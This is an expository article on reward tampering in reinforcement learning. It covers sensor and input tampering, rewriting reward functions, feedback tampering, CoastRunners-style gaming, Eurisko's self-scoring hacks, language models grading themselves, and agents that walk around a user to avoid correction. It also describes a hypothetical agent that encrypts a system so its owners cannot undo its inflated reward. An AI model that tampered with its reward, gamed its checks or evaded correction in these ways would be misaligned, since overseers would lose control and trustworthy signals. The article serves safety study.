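# The ways a reinforcement learning agent can tamper with its reward

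## The reward process and the points where an agent can interfere with it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer chooses the reward so that collecting it amounts to doing some task, such as winning at Go or driving a car to its destination. In a real system, the reward depends on sensors, a program that computes it, a channel that delivers it, and often people whose judgments adjust the program. The *reward process* is everything that turns the state of the world into the reward the agent receives, and *reward tampering* is inappropriate influence by the agent on that process. An older word for reward tampering, "wireheading", goes back to a 1969 story by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven about addicts with a wire in the brain's pleasure centre. Writers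 on AI use the word in wider and narrower senses.

### Agents, rewards and a grid of rocks and diamonds

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the environment enters a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Over an episode of $m$ steps, the agent's problem is to find the policy that achieves

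$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} R(S_t)\Big].$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a toy example that recurs in this literature. An agent moves about a small grid and pushes objects around, as in the warehouse puzzle Sokoban. The grid holds three rocks, one diamond and a goal area. At every time step the reward is

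$$R_t = (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) - (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The count is added to the agent's total reward at each step, so the agent gets more reward by bringing the diamond in sooner. If it does so at step 5 of a 20-step episode and keeps the rocks out, its total is 16. If it also lets a rock in at step 10, the rock cancels the diamond from then on and the total is 5. In this basic version, the agent can move only the objects. The rule for scoring them and the means of observing them are both outside the grid. Later variants let the agent change one or the other.

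The plain grid is built on the assumption, stated openly in textbooks, that the agent cannot tamper with the computation of its reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard introduction to the field, places the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's absolute control. A robot's motors and sensors therefore count as part of the environment. The computation of reward does too, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power "to change arbitrarily".

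The reward is computed in the environment, which the agent's actions can affect, so an agent without arbitrary control over its reward computation may still have some control over it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that every task specification exists physically somewhere, as a reward function stored on a computer or as preferences in a person's head. An agent that acts in the world might be able to reach either of these, though an agent sealed inside a simulator cannot.

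### Following one reward from the world to the agent

Imagine the grid built on a tabletop. A small robot pushes real stones and a glass diamond, and a camera hangs over the goal area. One reward then travels like this:

$$\text{world state} \rightarrow \text{sensor} \rightarrow \text{observation} \rightarrow \text{reward function} \rightarrow \text{reward signal} \rightarrow \text{agent}$$

The state is that the diamond is in the goal area. The camera, a sensor, turns light into an image, which is the observation. A program counts the diamonds and rocks in the image and subtracts the number of rocks from the number of diamonds. This program is the *implemented reward function*, which may differ from what the designer intended. It outputs the reward signal, in this case 1, which the computer stores in memory and passes to the robot's learning algorithm.

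Designers often use a learned function, called a *reward model*, instead of writing the counting program by hand. A person watches clips of the robot and marks the ones she prefers, and a training procedure fits the function to her judgments. In many designs, she continues to correct the reward model while the agent acts. Her feedback determines how the model calculates all later rewards, rather than being attached to any single one.

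The robot could interfere at several points. It could push a stone in front of the camera or stick a picture of a diamond on the lens. Both are *sensor manipulation*, the physical form of *input tampering*, which means giving the reward function false information about the world. *MONA* (2025) includes a simulated case in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it registers the block going in. By pushing another block into the camera's line of sight, the agent can collect the reward more than once. A robot with access to the computer could also tamper with the input after the camera has taken the image, by swapping the file.

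At the next step in the process, the robot could edit the counting program so that stones score +1, or leave the program intact and write a large number into the memory that holds the result. Both are *reward function tampering*. If the reward function learns from a person, the robot could engage in *feedback tampering* by keeping her from giving feedback, or by misleading her into approving something she would reject if she understood it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), list the same vulnerable components: the feedback, the observation, the code of the reward model, and the machine register that holds the reward signal.

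What all these moves have in common is a gap between two numbers. The *observed reward* is the one the agent receives. The *intended reward* is the one it would receive if the process measured the intended task correctly. Everitt and Hutter write $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in place at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ for the one the designer intended, so that

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_t^* = R(S_t; \Theta_*).$$

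When the reward function receives an observation $O_t$ instead of the state itself, the observed reward becomes $R(O_t; \Theta_t)$. This can differ from the intended reward because the function is wrong or because the observation misrepresents the state. Even a correct function can therefore give the wrong reward, for example if a picture is taped over the camera lens.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent may well learn from experience that the goal is the number, not the diamonds that the number reports. In an untampered history, a high number arrived each time a diamond did. This record fits two hypotheses equally well: that diamonds are rewarded, and that the arrival of the number is rewarded. No observation can refute the second. The two hypotheses lead to different actions only once the agent can produce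 the number without the diamond.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives close to the simplest possible example of a gap between implemented and intended reward. A language model answers a prompt with a text $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1 for that text. The implemented reward is $g$, while the intended reward is the true quality of $y$. A model that grades imperfect answers honestly receives less than 1, while a model that always writes $g = 1$ receives the maximum even if $y$ is nonsense. The model can do this without breaking into the reward process, because the designer lets it compute its own reward, a computation that the textbook boundary between agent and environment places outside the agent's control.

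### Tampering and gaming

An agent can get high observed reward but low intended reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward process without tampering with the process itself. This is called *reward gaming*. The best-known example is an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its loop to reach them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went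 the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The agent changed nothing in the reward process, and the scoring rule worked as written. The failure occurred because the researchers used the score as a proxy for finishing the race.

A bug in Super Mario World makes tampering possible by letting a player run arbitrary code from inside the game through the right sequence of moves. Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent could, in principle, use this bug to program a higher score for itself, which would replace the programmers' rule for turning play into points. They called existing examples of this kind "somewhat contrived", but that judgment predates today's language-model agents.

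Gaming is easy to produce in current systems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted small safety test environments into text and had language models play them, recording both the reward the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. One environment is a miniature boat race with arrow tiles around a circuit. In the run the paper illustrates, GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off it, even though it noted in its written reasoning that it had been oscillating. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 in observed reward and 12.66 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove proper laps, averaged 24.07 and 48.42. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which got more points by cheating than it would have by racing, GPT-5-mini used a small exploit that earned less reward than racing. Its behavior therefore looks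 as much like poor exploration as like skill at finding loopholes.

The line between gaming and tampering is less sharp than the two video games suggest. Everitt and Hutter state explicitly that reward function tampering cannot be identified in a standard Markov decision process, where some states carry high reward and the agent goes to them. To identify tampering, someone must first designate part of the environment as the implemented reward function and then specify which kinds of influence on it are acceptable. Some influence is welcome. A robot that goes to its user and gets a mistaken reward function corrected has changed the reward process in a way the user wants. The definition of tampering includes the word "inappropriate" to exclude such cases.

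Input tampering is on the border between reward tampering and reward gaming. The robot that tapes a picture to the lens alters the reward process, because the sensor is part of that process, but it leaves the reward function unchanged and only gives it misleading input. For this reason, Everitt and Hutter also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A more accurate reward function can in principle cure gaming, for example by penalising the boat for leaving the course or by letting a person mark down the circling. But a more accurate function does not stop an agent from replacing it. Leike and colleagues conclude that tampering may call for stronger software and hardware around the reward model and the feedback that trains it. Everitt and Hutter doubt that such defences will hold against increasingly capable agents,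 and instead look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

### The path rule

Researchers use *causal influence diagrams* to judge whether an agent has something to gain from tampering with its reward. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for events in the world and diamonds for the quantities the agent maximizes, in this case rewards. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

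An *instrumental goal* is something an agent brings about because it leads to more reward. Under the path rule, influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. This is because the agent can affect the variable only if a path runs to it from an action, and gains from doing so only if a path runs from the variable to a reward.

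In the plain grid, the first action $A_1$ affects the next state $S_2$, which determines the reward $R_2$. The designer wants the agent to get reward through this path, $A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2$, by moving the diamond. If the agent can also alter the reward function, there is a second path, $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$, which runs through the reward function and bypasses the objects. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, colour the first kind of path green and the second red. Fixes of this type redesign the agent's objective to remove the red path and keep the green one.

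Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave the rule a precise form. Let $D$ be the decision, $\mathbf{pa}^D$ the information available to the agent when it decides, and $\mathcal{U}$ the total reward. Write $X_d$ for the value the variable $X$ would take under decision $d$, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for the total reward if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision had its usual effects along every other route. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ when the expected difference between these two totals is nonzero under every optimal policy $\pi$:

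$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \;\big|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0.$$

Put more loosely, the question is whether it would matter what effect the agent had on $X$ if it could choose that effect separately from all its others. When the path is missing, the difference is zero, whatever numerical values the model uses. The theorem covers only a single decision, but choosing a whole policy in a Markov decision process counts as one.

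In their example, a system recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift those opinions, for instance by stirring strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict. The user's initial opinions also affect clicks, but they create no such incentive because the system cannot change them. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, provided the model predicts what the original user would have clicked and its predictions do not reflect the effects of earlier posts.

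Everitt and Hutter refine the rule for agents that act repeatedly. Sometimes every path from a variable to a reward runs through one of the agent's own later actions. For example, a lamp that helps the robot find the diamond affects the reward only through what the robot then does. In such a case, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to get better information. Everitt and Hutter reserve the term "tampering incentive" for variables that the agent can affect and that have at least one path to a reward that doesn't pass through its later actions.

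A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot establish that one is present. An arrow shows that one thing affects another, but not how strongly or whether the effect is positive or negative. For example, two agents that can rewrite their reward functions may have identical diagrams even though the first would multiply its reward a hundredfold by doing so and the second already receives the maximum reward in every state, so has no reason to. Everitt and colleagues prove only that, for a diagram that contains the path, *some* choice of numerical relationships produces the incentive. They say that such a diagram "admits" the incentive.

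Even a negative result is reliable only if the diagram is correct. An analyst who leaves out an arrow is claiming that no influence exists there, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the causal relationships. They add that many of these follow directly from how the designer built the agent and its objective. That is fair for questions such as which function scores which state, but much less reassuring about bugs. Anyone who drew a diagram of Super Mario World before players found the code-execution trick would have left out the arrow representing it.

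*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable, while intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. Intentionally causing an outcome also requires a path from the decision through the outcome to the reward, but a side effect does not. A robot that knocks the camera askew on its way to the diamond has corrupted its own reward process without any incentive to do so, and the path rule does not predict this. Even where a path exists, a particular agent may never use it. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because these indicate how agents behave as their capability grows without limit, and they acknowledge that an actual agent's behavior also depends on its training algorithm, its data and even the random seed.

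## Rewriting the reward function or overwriting its output

An agent can tamper with its reward function by overwriting the function's output or by changing the function itself. Everitt and Hutter (2018) note in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, which their 2019 paper replaced, that overwriting the output affects the reward at one time step, while changing the function may affect the reward at all later steps.

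Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a robot normally earns 0.2 per step, and 50 steps remain. If the robot writes a 1 into the memory that holds the reward signal, it gains 0.8 for that step. If it edits the program that computes the reward to return 1 in every state, it gains 0.8 at each of the 50 steps, or 40 in total. To gain 40 through the signal, it has to write to the memory 50 times, or write once and then prevent anything else from overwriting the value.

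Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical reinforcement learning agent that administers a computer system. It monitors the system's memory, storage and network, blocks attacks and installs patches. Its designers have carefully crafted a reward for the system's performance and integrity. While inspecting a suspicious process, the agent finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its reward. It doesn't need to understand how it was built to find the variable, because the correlation is enough to identify it. By changing the variable, the agent can raise its reward many orders of magnitude above the normal range. It then starts to encrypt the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again, which harms the owners more than the false reward does.

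Rats have done something similar. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in a reward region of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small shock there. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that the rats pressed the lever without rest and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. Each press produced only one pulse, so they had to keep pressing.

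### Eurisko

Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, interfered with its own scoring in both piecemeal and lasting ways. It searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields ranging from number theory to chip design. It gave each a score called its Worth and could rewrite its own rules.

Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program invented, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. He could not see why at first, but eventually found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's profile of the project, gives a matching account, in which the rule's Worth kept rising during a run although the rule did nothing useful.

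H59 falsified the records that its Worth score depended on, without changing how Worth was calculated or writing the score directly. It had to do this again for each new discovery, much as an agent that overwrites its reward signal must do so at each step.

In the other incident, Eurisko changed its goal itself. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's recollection of leaving the program to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. With a single edit, it had changed its rules of judgment to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries. It could then meet its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

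Eurisko's most famous success was a case of gaming, in which it exploited rules without changing them. In 1981, it designed the fleet that won a national tournament of Traveller, a spaceship war game. Under the tournament rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough crew. The organizers later closed the loopholes.

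The two tampering incidents are good evidence that a scoring process is vulnerable when the things it scores can write to it, but weaker evidence about what a planning agent would do. Eurisko was not a reinforcement learning agent, and nothing in Lenat's account of H59 suggests that the rule predicted its own future Worth. The program generated variants of its rules and favored those with high scores, so it favored a rule that happened to raise its own score.

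Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could access all of its code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually placed a small "meta-level" of code beyond the program's reach. Yampolskiy expects hidden or hardwired reward functions to work for early systems but fail for superintelligent ones, which could break the protection, act through a third party, or pressure the designers. He also doubts a milder scheme that lets the agent edit its function but restores the original after a short time, since the agent can repeat the edit. In the example of the robot with 50 steps left, a reset after every step would replace one edit worth 40 with 50 edits worth 0.8 each, which would slow the robot down but still let it gain from every edit.

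### A model in which the reward function changes

Everitt and Hutter model this kind of tampering by letting the reward function change during the episode. As before, the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. The new element is a probability distribution for the next function:

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The reward function at the next time step depends on the current one, because it usually stays the same. It also depends on the state and the agent's action, because the agent may be able to edit it, and on the intended reward function, because a user who knows what she wants may correct it. The model can also represent an overwritten reward signal as a change to the function, which returns the maximum reward for one step and then reverts.

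The user's corrections and the agent's edits both enter through this distribution, so it is not enough on its own to distinguish legitimate influence from tampering. Everitt and Hutter add a set of *intended-function conditions*, the circumstances in which the user hopes the implemented function will match the intended one, either immediately or after some corrections. She typically assumes, perhaps implicitly, that the agent will not edit the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. Formally, the conditions are a set of state-action pairs. The agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of the conditions to fail.

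This definition makes tampering depend on the user's assumptions rather than on how much harm results. One of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design its own update. If the user assumes that all updates come from the manufacturer, the agent tampers even if its update is an improvement.

### The grid with a user and two switches

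In the grid version of this model, Everitt and Hutter add a user and two switches to the rocks and diamonds. Their drawing shows one diamond and two rocks, one rock fewer than in the plain grid. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own switch tile, which flips the parameter's sign when the agent steps on it. When the agent steps on the user's tile, both parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds, and becomes the intended one if the agent steps on the user's tile and stays off the switches.

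Assume the goal area has room for all three objects. A standard agent, which maximizes the reward it receives, does best with both parameters at +1 and everything in the goal area. Its observed reward is then $1 + 2 = 3$ per step, while the intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$.

In the drawing, the agent starts directly above the user and needs at least four moves to set both parameters to +1. The first move takes it onto the user's tile, which corrects both parameters. The other three take it to the rock switch, which turns the value of rocks back to +1. The agent has received the user's correction and undone half of it, so it has met one condition and violated the other.

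If the goal area had room for only two objects, the two rocks would earn the highest possible reward under the faulty starting function. The agent would then have no reason to touch a switch, but it would still have a reason to avoid the user.

### Scoring the future with the present function

Everitt and Hutter trace the main remedy to the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. The program makes a change only after proving that the change is beneficial. If it judged changes by the reward function they would install, it could easily justify a function that returned the maximum in every state. Schmidhuber therefore had the program judge every possible future by the reward function in place when it decides. Everitt and Hutter call this *current-reward-function optimization*.

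At time $k$, a standard agent and a current-reward-function agent maximize the expected values of two different sums:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)}_{\text{standard}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)}_{\text{current reward function}}$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. The standard sum scores each future state with the function in place when that state arrives, so the agent can raise the total by changing either the states or the functions. The other sum scores every future state with the present function $\Theta_k$, so editing a later function brings no direct gain. The agent might score higher if $\Theta_k$ were different, but $\Theta_k$ is already fixed by the time it acts.

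To optimize the second sum, an agent must be able to imagine future states separately from the rewards they will bring, and be allowed to query its reward function about them. This suits agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. Many practical agents are instead model-free, which means they learn directly how much reward to expect from each action. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter left open how to build a model-free version.

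A year later, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt and colleagues built an agent that avoided tampering with its reward function in a small grid. The grid held more rocks than diamonds, and a movable word determined which of the two earned reward. At the start, the word was set to reward diamonds. The researchers trained one value function to predict the number of diamonds in the goal area and another to predict the number of rocks, and the agent maximized whichever one matched the current reward function. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The new agent left the word alone, received less reward and did much better at the intended task of collecting diamonds. The method required the researchers to know in advance the two quantities that any reward function in that grid could count, which would be difficult for a task like driving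 a car.

### Resisting correction and ignoring it

A current-reward-function agent can undo its own work. It may push rocks into the goal area for several steps, encounter the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. This is an example of *time-inconsistency*, in which an agent's preferred plan changes because its objective has changed. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways of planning for such changes, which lead to opposite behavior toward the user.

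A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is in place at that time. It therefore again has an indirect reason to care about later reward functions, because they determine what it will do, and it evaluates the results with its current one. The table compares the three possible outcomes in the grid, showing the reward per step once the objects are in place.

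| What happens to the function | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Score by the starting function | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent preserves it | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| The agent sets both parameters to +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| The user corrects it | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The standard agent optimizes observed reward, so it sets both parameters to +1. The TI-considering agent optimizes the starting reward function, so it preserves that function, walks around the user and collects rocks. A correction would make it bring in the diamond and keep the rocks out, which the starting function scores at −1 instead of 2.

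This agent never touches a switch, yet it does worst of all by the intended reward. It also tampers under Everitt and Hutter's definition, because it breaks the condition that the agent does not walk around the user. They claim only that, under certain assumptions, a TI-considering agent can have no instrumental goal for its reward function except to preserve it. That is reassuring when the reward function is right from the start, but in this grid the function is wrong.

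A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, although it will actually follow whichever function is in place at the time. It first plans to collect rocks. A wall blocks one side of its starting tile, so the shortest way to the rocks crosses the user's tile, and the agent has no reason to take a detour. After one move, the user has corrected the reward function. The agent then makes a new plan and collects the diamond, so its observed and intended rewards are both 1.

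The layout helps here because a TI-ignoring agent has no more reason to look for the user than to avoid her. If she stood in a corner away from the rocks, the agent would collect rocks for the whole episode and get an intended reward of −2 per step, the same as the agent that resists correction. A user can correct a TI-ignoring agent, but only if she reaches it.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already proved related theorems about idealized agents that can change their own utility functions, which play the role of reward functions. Their example is a chess program that enters its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also enter a command that makes its utility function always return 1. They compare three agents in this position.

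The *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will then have. For this agent, it is optimal to install the constant function. If $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step, the constant function yields

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and no policy can do better, since utilities never exceed 1.

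Like the TI-considering agent, the *realistic* agent scores the future by its current utility function and foresees how a change would affect its behavior. It leaves the bug alone, because a version of itself that gets full marks for any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are equally good according to the original utility function. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches.

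The *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but does not foresee that modifying itself will affect its later choices. It values modifying itself and leaving itself alone equally, so it may do either. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues treated this indifference as a defect, since the agent might damage itself by accident. In the later grid, the same indifference allows the user to correct a TI-ignoring agent.

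Whether it is safer for an agent to anticipate changes to its reward function or to ignore them depends on who is likely to make the changes. Everitt and Hutter (2018) point out that an agent that anticipates changes will guard against hackers and take more care when it modifies itself. An agent that ignores them lets its designers fix mistakes, although correcting the agent does not correct any helper programs it has built. Everitt and Hutter also note that an agent that ignores changes will not resist being converted into one that anticipates them, while the reverse conversion will meet resistance. A designer who is unsure of the reward function therefore has a reason to start with an agent that ignores changes.

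Whether an agent is TI-ignoring or TI-considering may depend on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will take the best actions afterward, while SARSA uses the actions the agent actually takes next. Drawing on other researchers' analyses, Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring agents and some variants of SARSA may produce TI-considering ones. A team that chooses an algorithm for speed or stability could therefore also be deciding how its agent treats correction.

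### Three assumptions and how they fail

Everitt and Hutter's claim about TI-considering agents requires the reward function to be private, uninformative and state-based.

The function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can read the function. For example, an agent negotiating with other agents might rewrite its function to convince them that it will cooperate.

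*Uninformative* means that the reward function carries no information about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. This assumption fails if the agent can learn something by changing the function and watching how the user reacts. A TI-ignoring agent does not need the assumption, because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

*State-based* means that the score for a moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, regardless of which reward function is in place. A designer could easily violate this by adding a penalty, meant to deter tampering, for every step at which the function differs from the original. Any change to the function would then directly lower the agent's score, so even a TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to keep the user from correcting the function. Everitt and colleagues observed in 2016 that their realistic agent needs no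 such penalty. They added that a blanket penalty would rule out useful changes, such as replacing the code with a faster equivalent, and that a penalty that exempts useful changes may be hard to write.

### Whether a rational agent would wirehead

Several writers have used reasoning like Schmidhuber's to conclude more generally that a sufficiently intelligent agent will refuse to wirehead. Yampolskiy saw a consensus forming around this view and quotes its main proponents at length.

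Steve Omohundro, who writes about the drives he expects in any advanced AI, imagines a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. It keeps count of its wins in memory and could increase the count directly. But its model of the world includes itself, so it can foresee that a version of itself that spends its time increasing the count will win fewer games. It will therefore work to avoid becoming that version. Daniel Dewey argues more abstractly that an agent chooses actions by its current utility function, and replacing that function will rarely lead to outcomes that the current one scores highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would make him more likely to kill.

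Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected value will not choose to change its utility function. The 2016 theorem about realistic agents is stronger. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard had shown that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas their result covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

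All these arguments assume that the agent scores the future by its present goal and that this goal concerns the world. Omohundro's machine values winning games, and the count in memory only records its wins. A standard reinforcement learning agent instead has the count itself as its objective. Everitt and Hutter showed in 2018 that if an agent foresees changes to itself and maximizes the sum of rewards it receives, it will preserve that objective but has no reason to preserve the reward function that supplies the rewards. Such an agent can rationally rewrite the function. Whether an agent refuses to wirehead therefore depends on how its designer sets up the objective, and greater intelligence does not make it refuse.

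Yampolskiy accepts part of this, writing that simple reinforcement learning agents do wirehead because they care only about the reward signal. He also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realize that its overall "meta-goal" was to fulfill goals in general, and then pick an easier one. That would be true of the hedonistic agent, but an agent that scores every future by its present function has no such meta-goal, because switching to an easier goal would gain it nothing under that function.

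Yampolskiy mainly objects to the assumption that an agent can tell what a change to itself will do. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but a real agent would not know the effects of a change so precisely. Even if an agent could predict the consequences of changes to its reward function with 99 percent accuracy, far better than any animal could, one self-modification decision in a hundred would be wrong, and Yampolskiy infers that it would lead to an unsafe change. Since a superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions per second, he concludes that it will go astray as soon as someone turns it on.

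If errors are independent, the probability that the agent gets $n$ such decisions right in a row is $0.99^n$. This falls to one half after 69 decisions, to 37 percent after 100, and to about 0.004 percent after 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but several other steps in the argument are unsound.

The trillions of decisions include every kind, but the error rate applies only to decisions about self-modification. An agent that considered one self-modification a day would have a 50% chance of lasting 69 days, which is unsafe but very different from failing at startup.

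A wrong decision is also not always unsafe, since an agent can err by rejecting a change that would have helped, which leaves its reward function as it was. A Gödel machine, which changes nothing without a proof, should mostly make this kind of error. Gandhi can likewise refuse a pill if he doesn't know what it does. Even a bad change may undo itself. Lenat reports that Eurisko once adopted a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated, and that this heuristic was one of the first it eliminated.

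This result depends most on the assumption that errors are independent. Prediction errors often share a cause, such as a flaw in the agent's model of itself. In an extreme case, there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw that makes every such decision wrong, and otherwise every decision is right. The average accuracy is again 99 percent, but the probability of never making an error is now also 99 percent, however many decisions the agent makes. Real agents would presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. However, shared causes can also make many agents fail at once. About ten of 1,000 agents with unrelated designs would have the flaw, whereas 1,000 copies of one agent would either all have it or all be free of it.

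The error rate need not stay constant either. If the chance of a harmful error at the $n$th decision is $\varepsilon_n$ and errors are independent, the probability of never making one is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon_n),$$

which is above zero exactly when the $\varepsilon_n$ are all below 1 and add up to a finite number. If the first is 1 percent and each later one is half the one before, they add up to 2 percent, and the agent has at least a 98 percent chance of never going wrong. Whether an agent could improve that quickly is another matter, since it would have to predict a system that was becoming more complicated with each change. Yampolskiy argues that chaotic physical systems and the limits of computation rule out perfect prediction. But refusing a crude change takes much less than perfect prediction. A chess program can tell that a utility function that always returns 1 will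 spoil its play without knowing the state of every particle in the universe. The difficult cases are small edits whose effects appear late.

The danger is greater than the 99 percent figure alone would indicate, for two reasons. First, an agent that searches through many possible changes and adopts the one with the highest predicted value will tend to choose one it has overestimated, so its predictions will be less accurate for the changes it adopts than for typical ones. Second, an agent that protects its current reward function has no tendency to return to an earlier one. After a harmful edit, it will protect the damaged function as it protected the original, just as the TI-considering agent in the grid keeps away from the user to protect a function that rewards rocks.

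The theorem about realistic agents does not answer Yampolskiy's objection, because it assumes that the agent knows how each of its actions will modify it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an important next step is a version in which the agent has to learn these effects. They also note that, although the theorem shows that the chess program will not change its utility function, the program might still alter the software that displays the board, so that the utility function receives false reports of victory.

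## Corrupting the feedback that trains a reward model

Protecting the current reward function helps only if that function is correct, and for most practical tasks nobody can write the correct one in advance. Designers therefore let people keep correcting a reward model while the agent works. If the agent finds a degenerate way to score well, they can notice it and rate it poorly. But the agent can then also gain reward by influencing the feedback people give the model. Everitt and Hutter treated this *feedback tampering* as a separate problem in 2019, then included it under reward function tampering in a 2021 revision.

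### How a reward model learns while the agent acts

At each time step $t$, the user supplies some feedback $D_t$, such as a choice between two clips, a demonstration or a spoken instruction. A training procedure, $RM$, turns all the feedback so far, $D_{1:t}$, into a reward function:

$$\Theta_t = RM(D_{1:t}), \qquad R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Everitt and Hutter call a procedure for learning the reward function naive if it takes feedback at face value, for instance by choosing the function that agrees with as many of the user's stated preferences as possible. The agent's actions affect the state, which affects the feedback, which affects the reward function. The agent can therefore influence its reward through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ as well as the intended one, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$.

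Their grid for this problem has two advisers in place of the switches. Before each episode, chance decides whether the user wants diamonds (+1) or not (−1), and likewise for rocks. An expert reports the true values. A fool, who is happy with anything, reports +1 for both. The naive reward model believes whichever adviser the agent visits. The grid holds one diamond and three rocks. If the goal area has room for all of them and the four combinations of wishes are equally likely, the average rewards per step, once the objects are in place, are:

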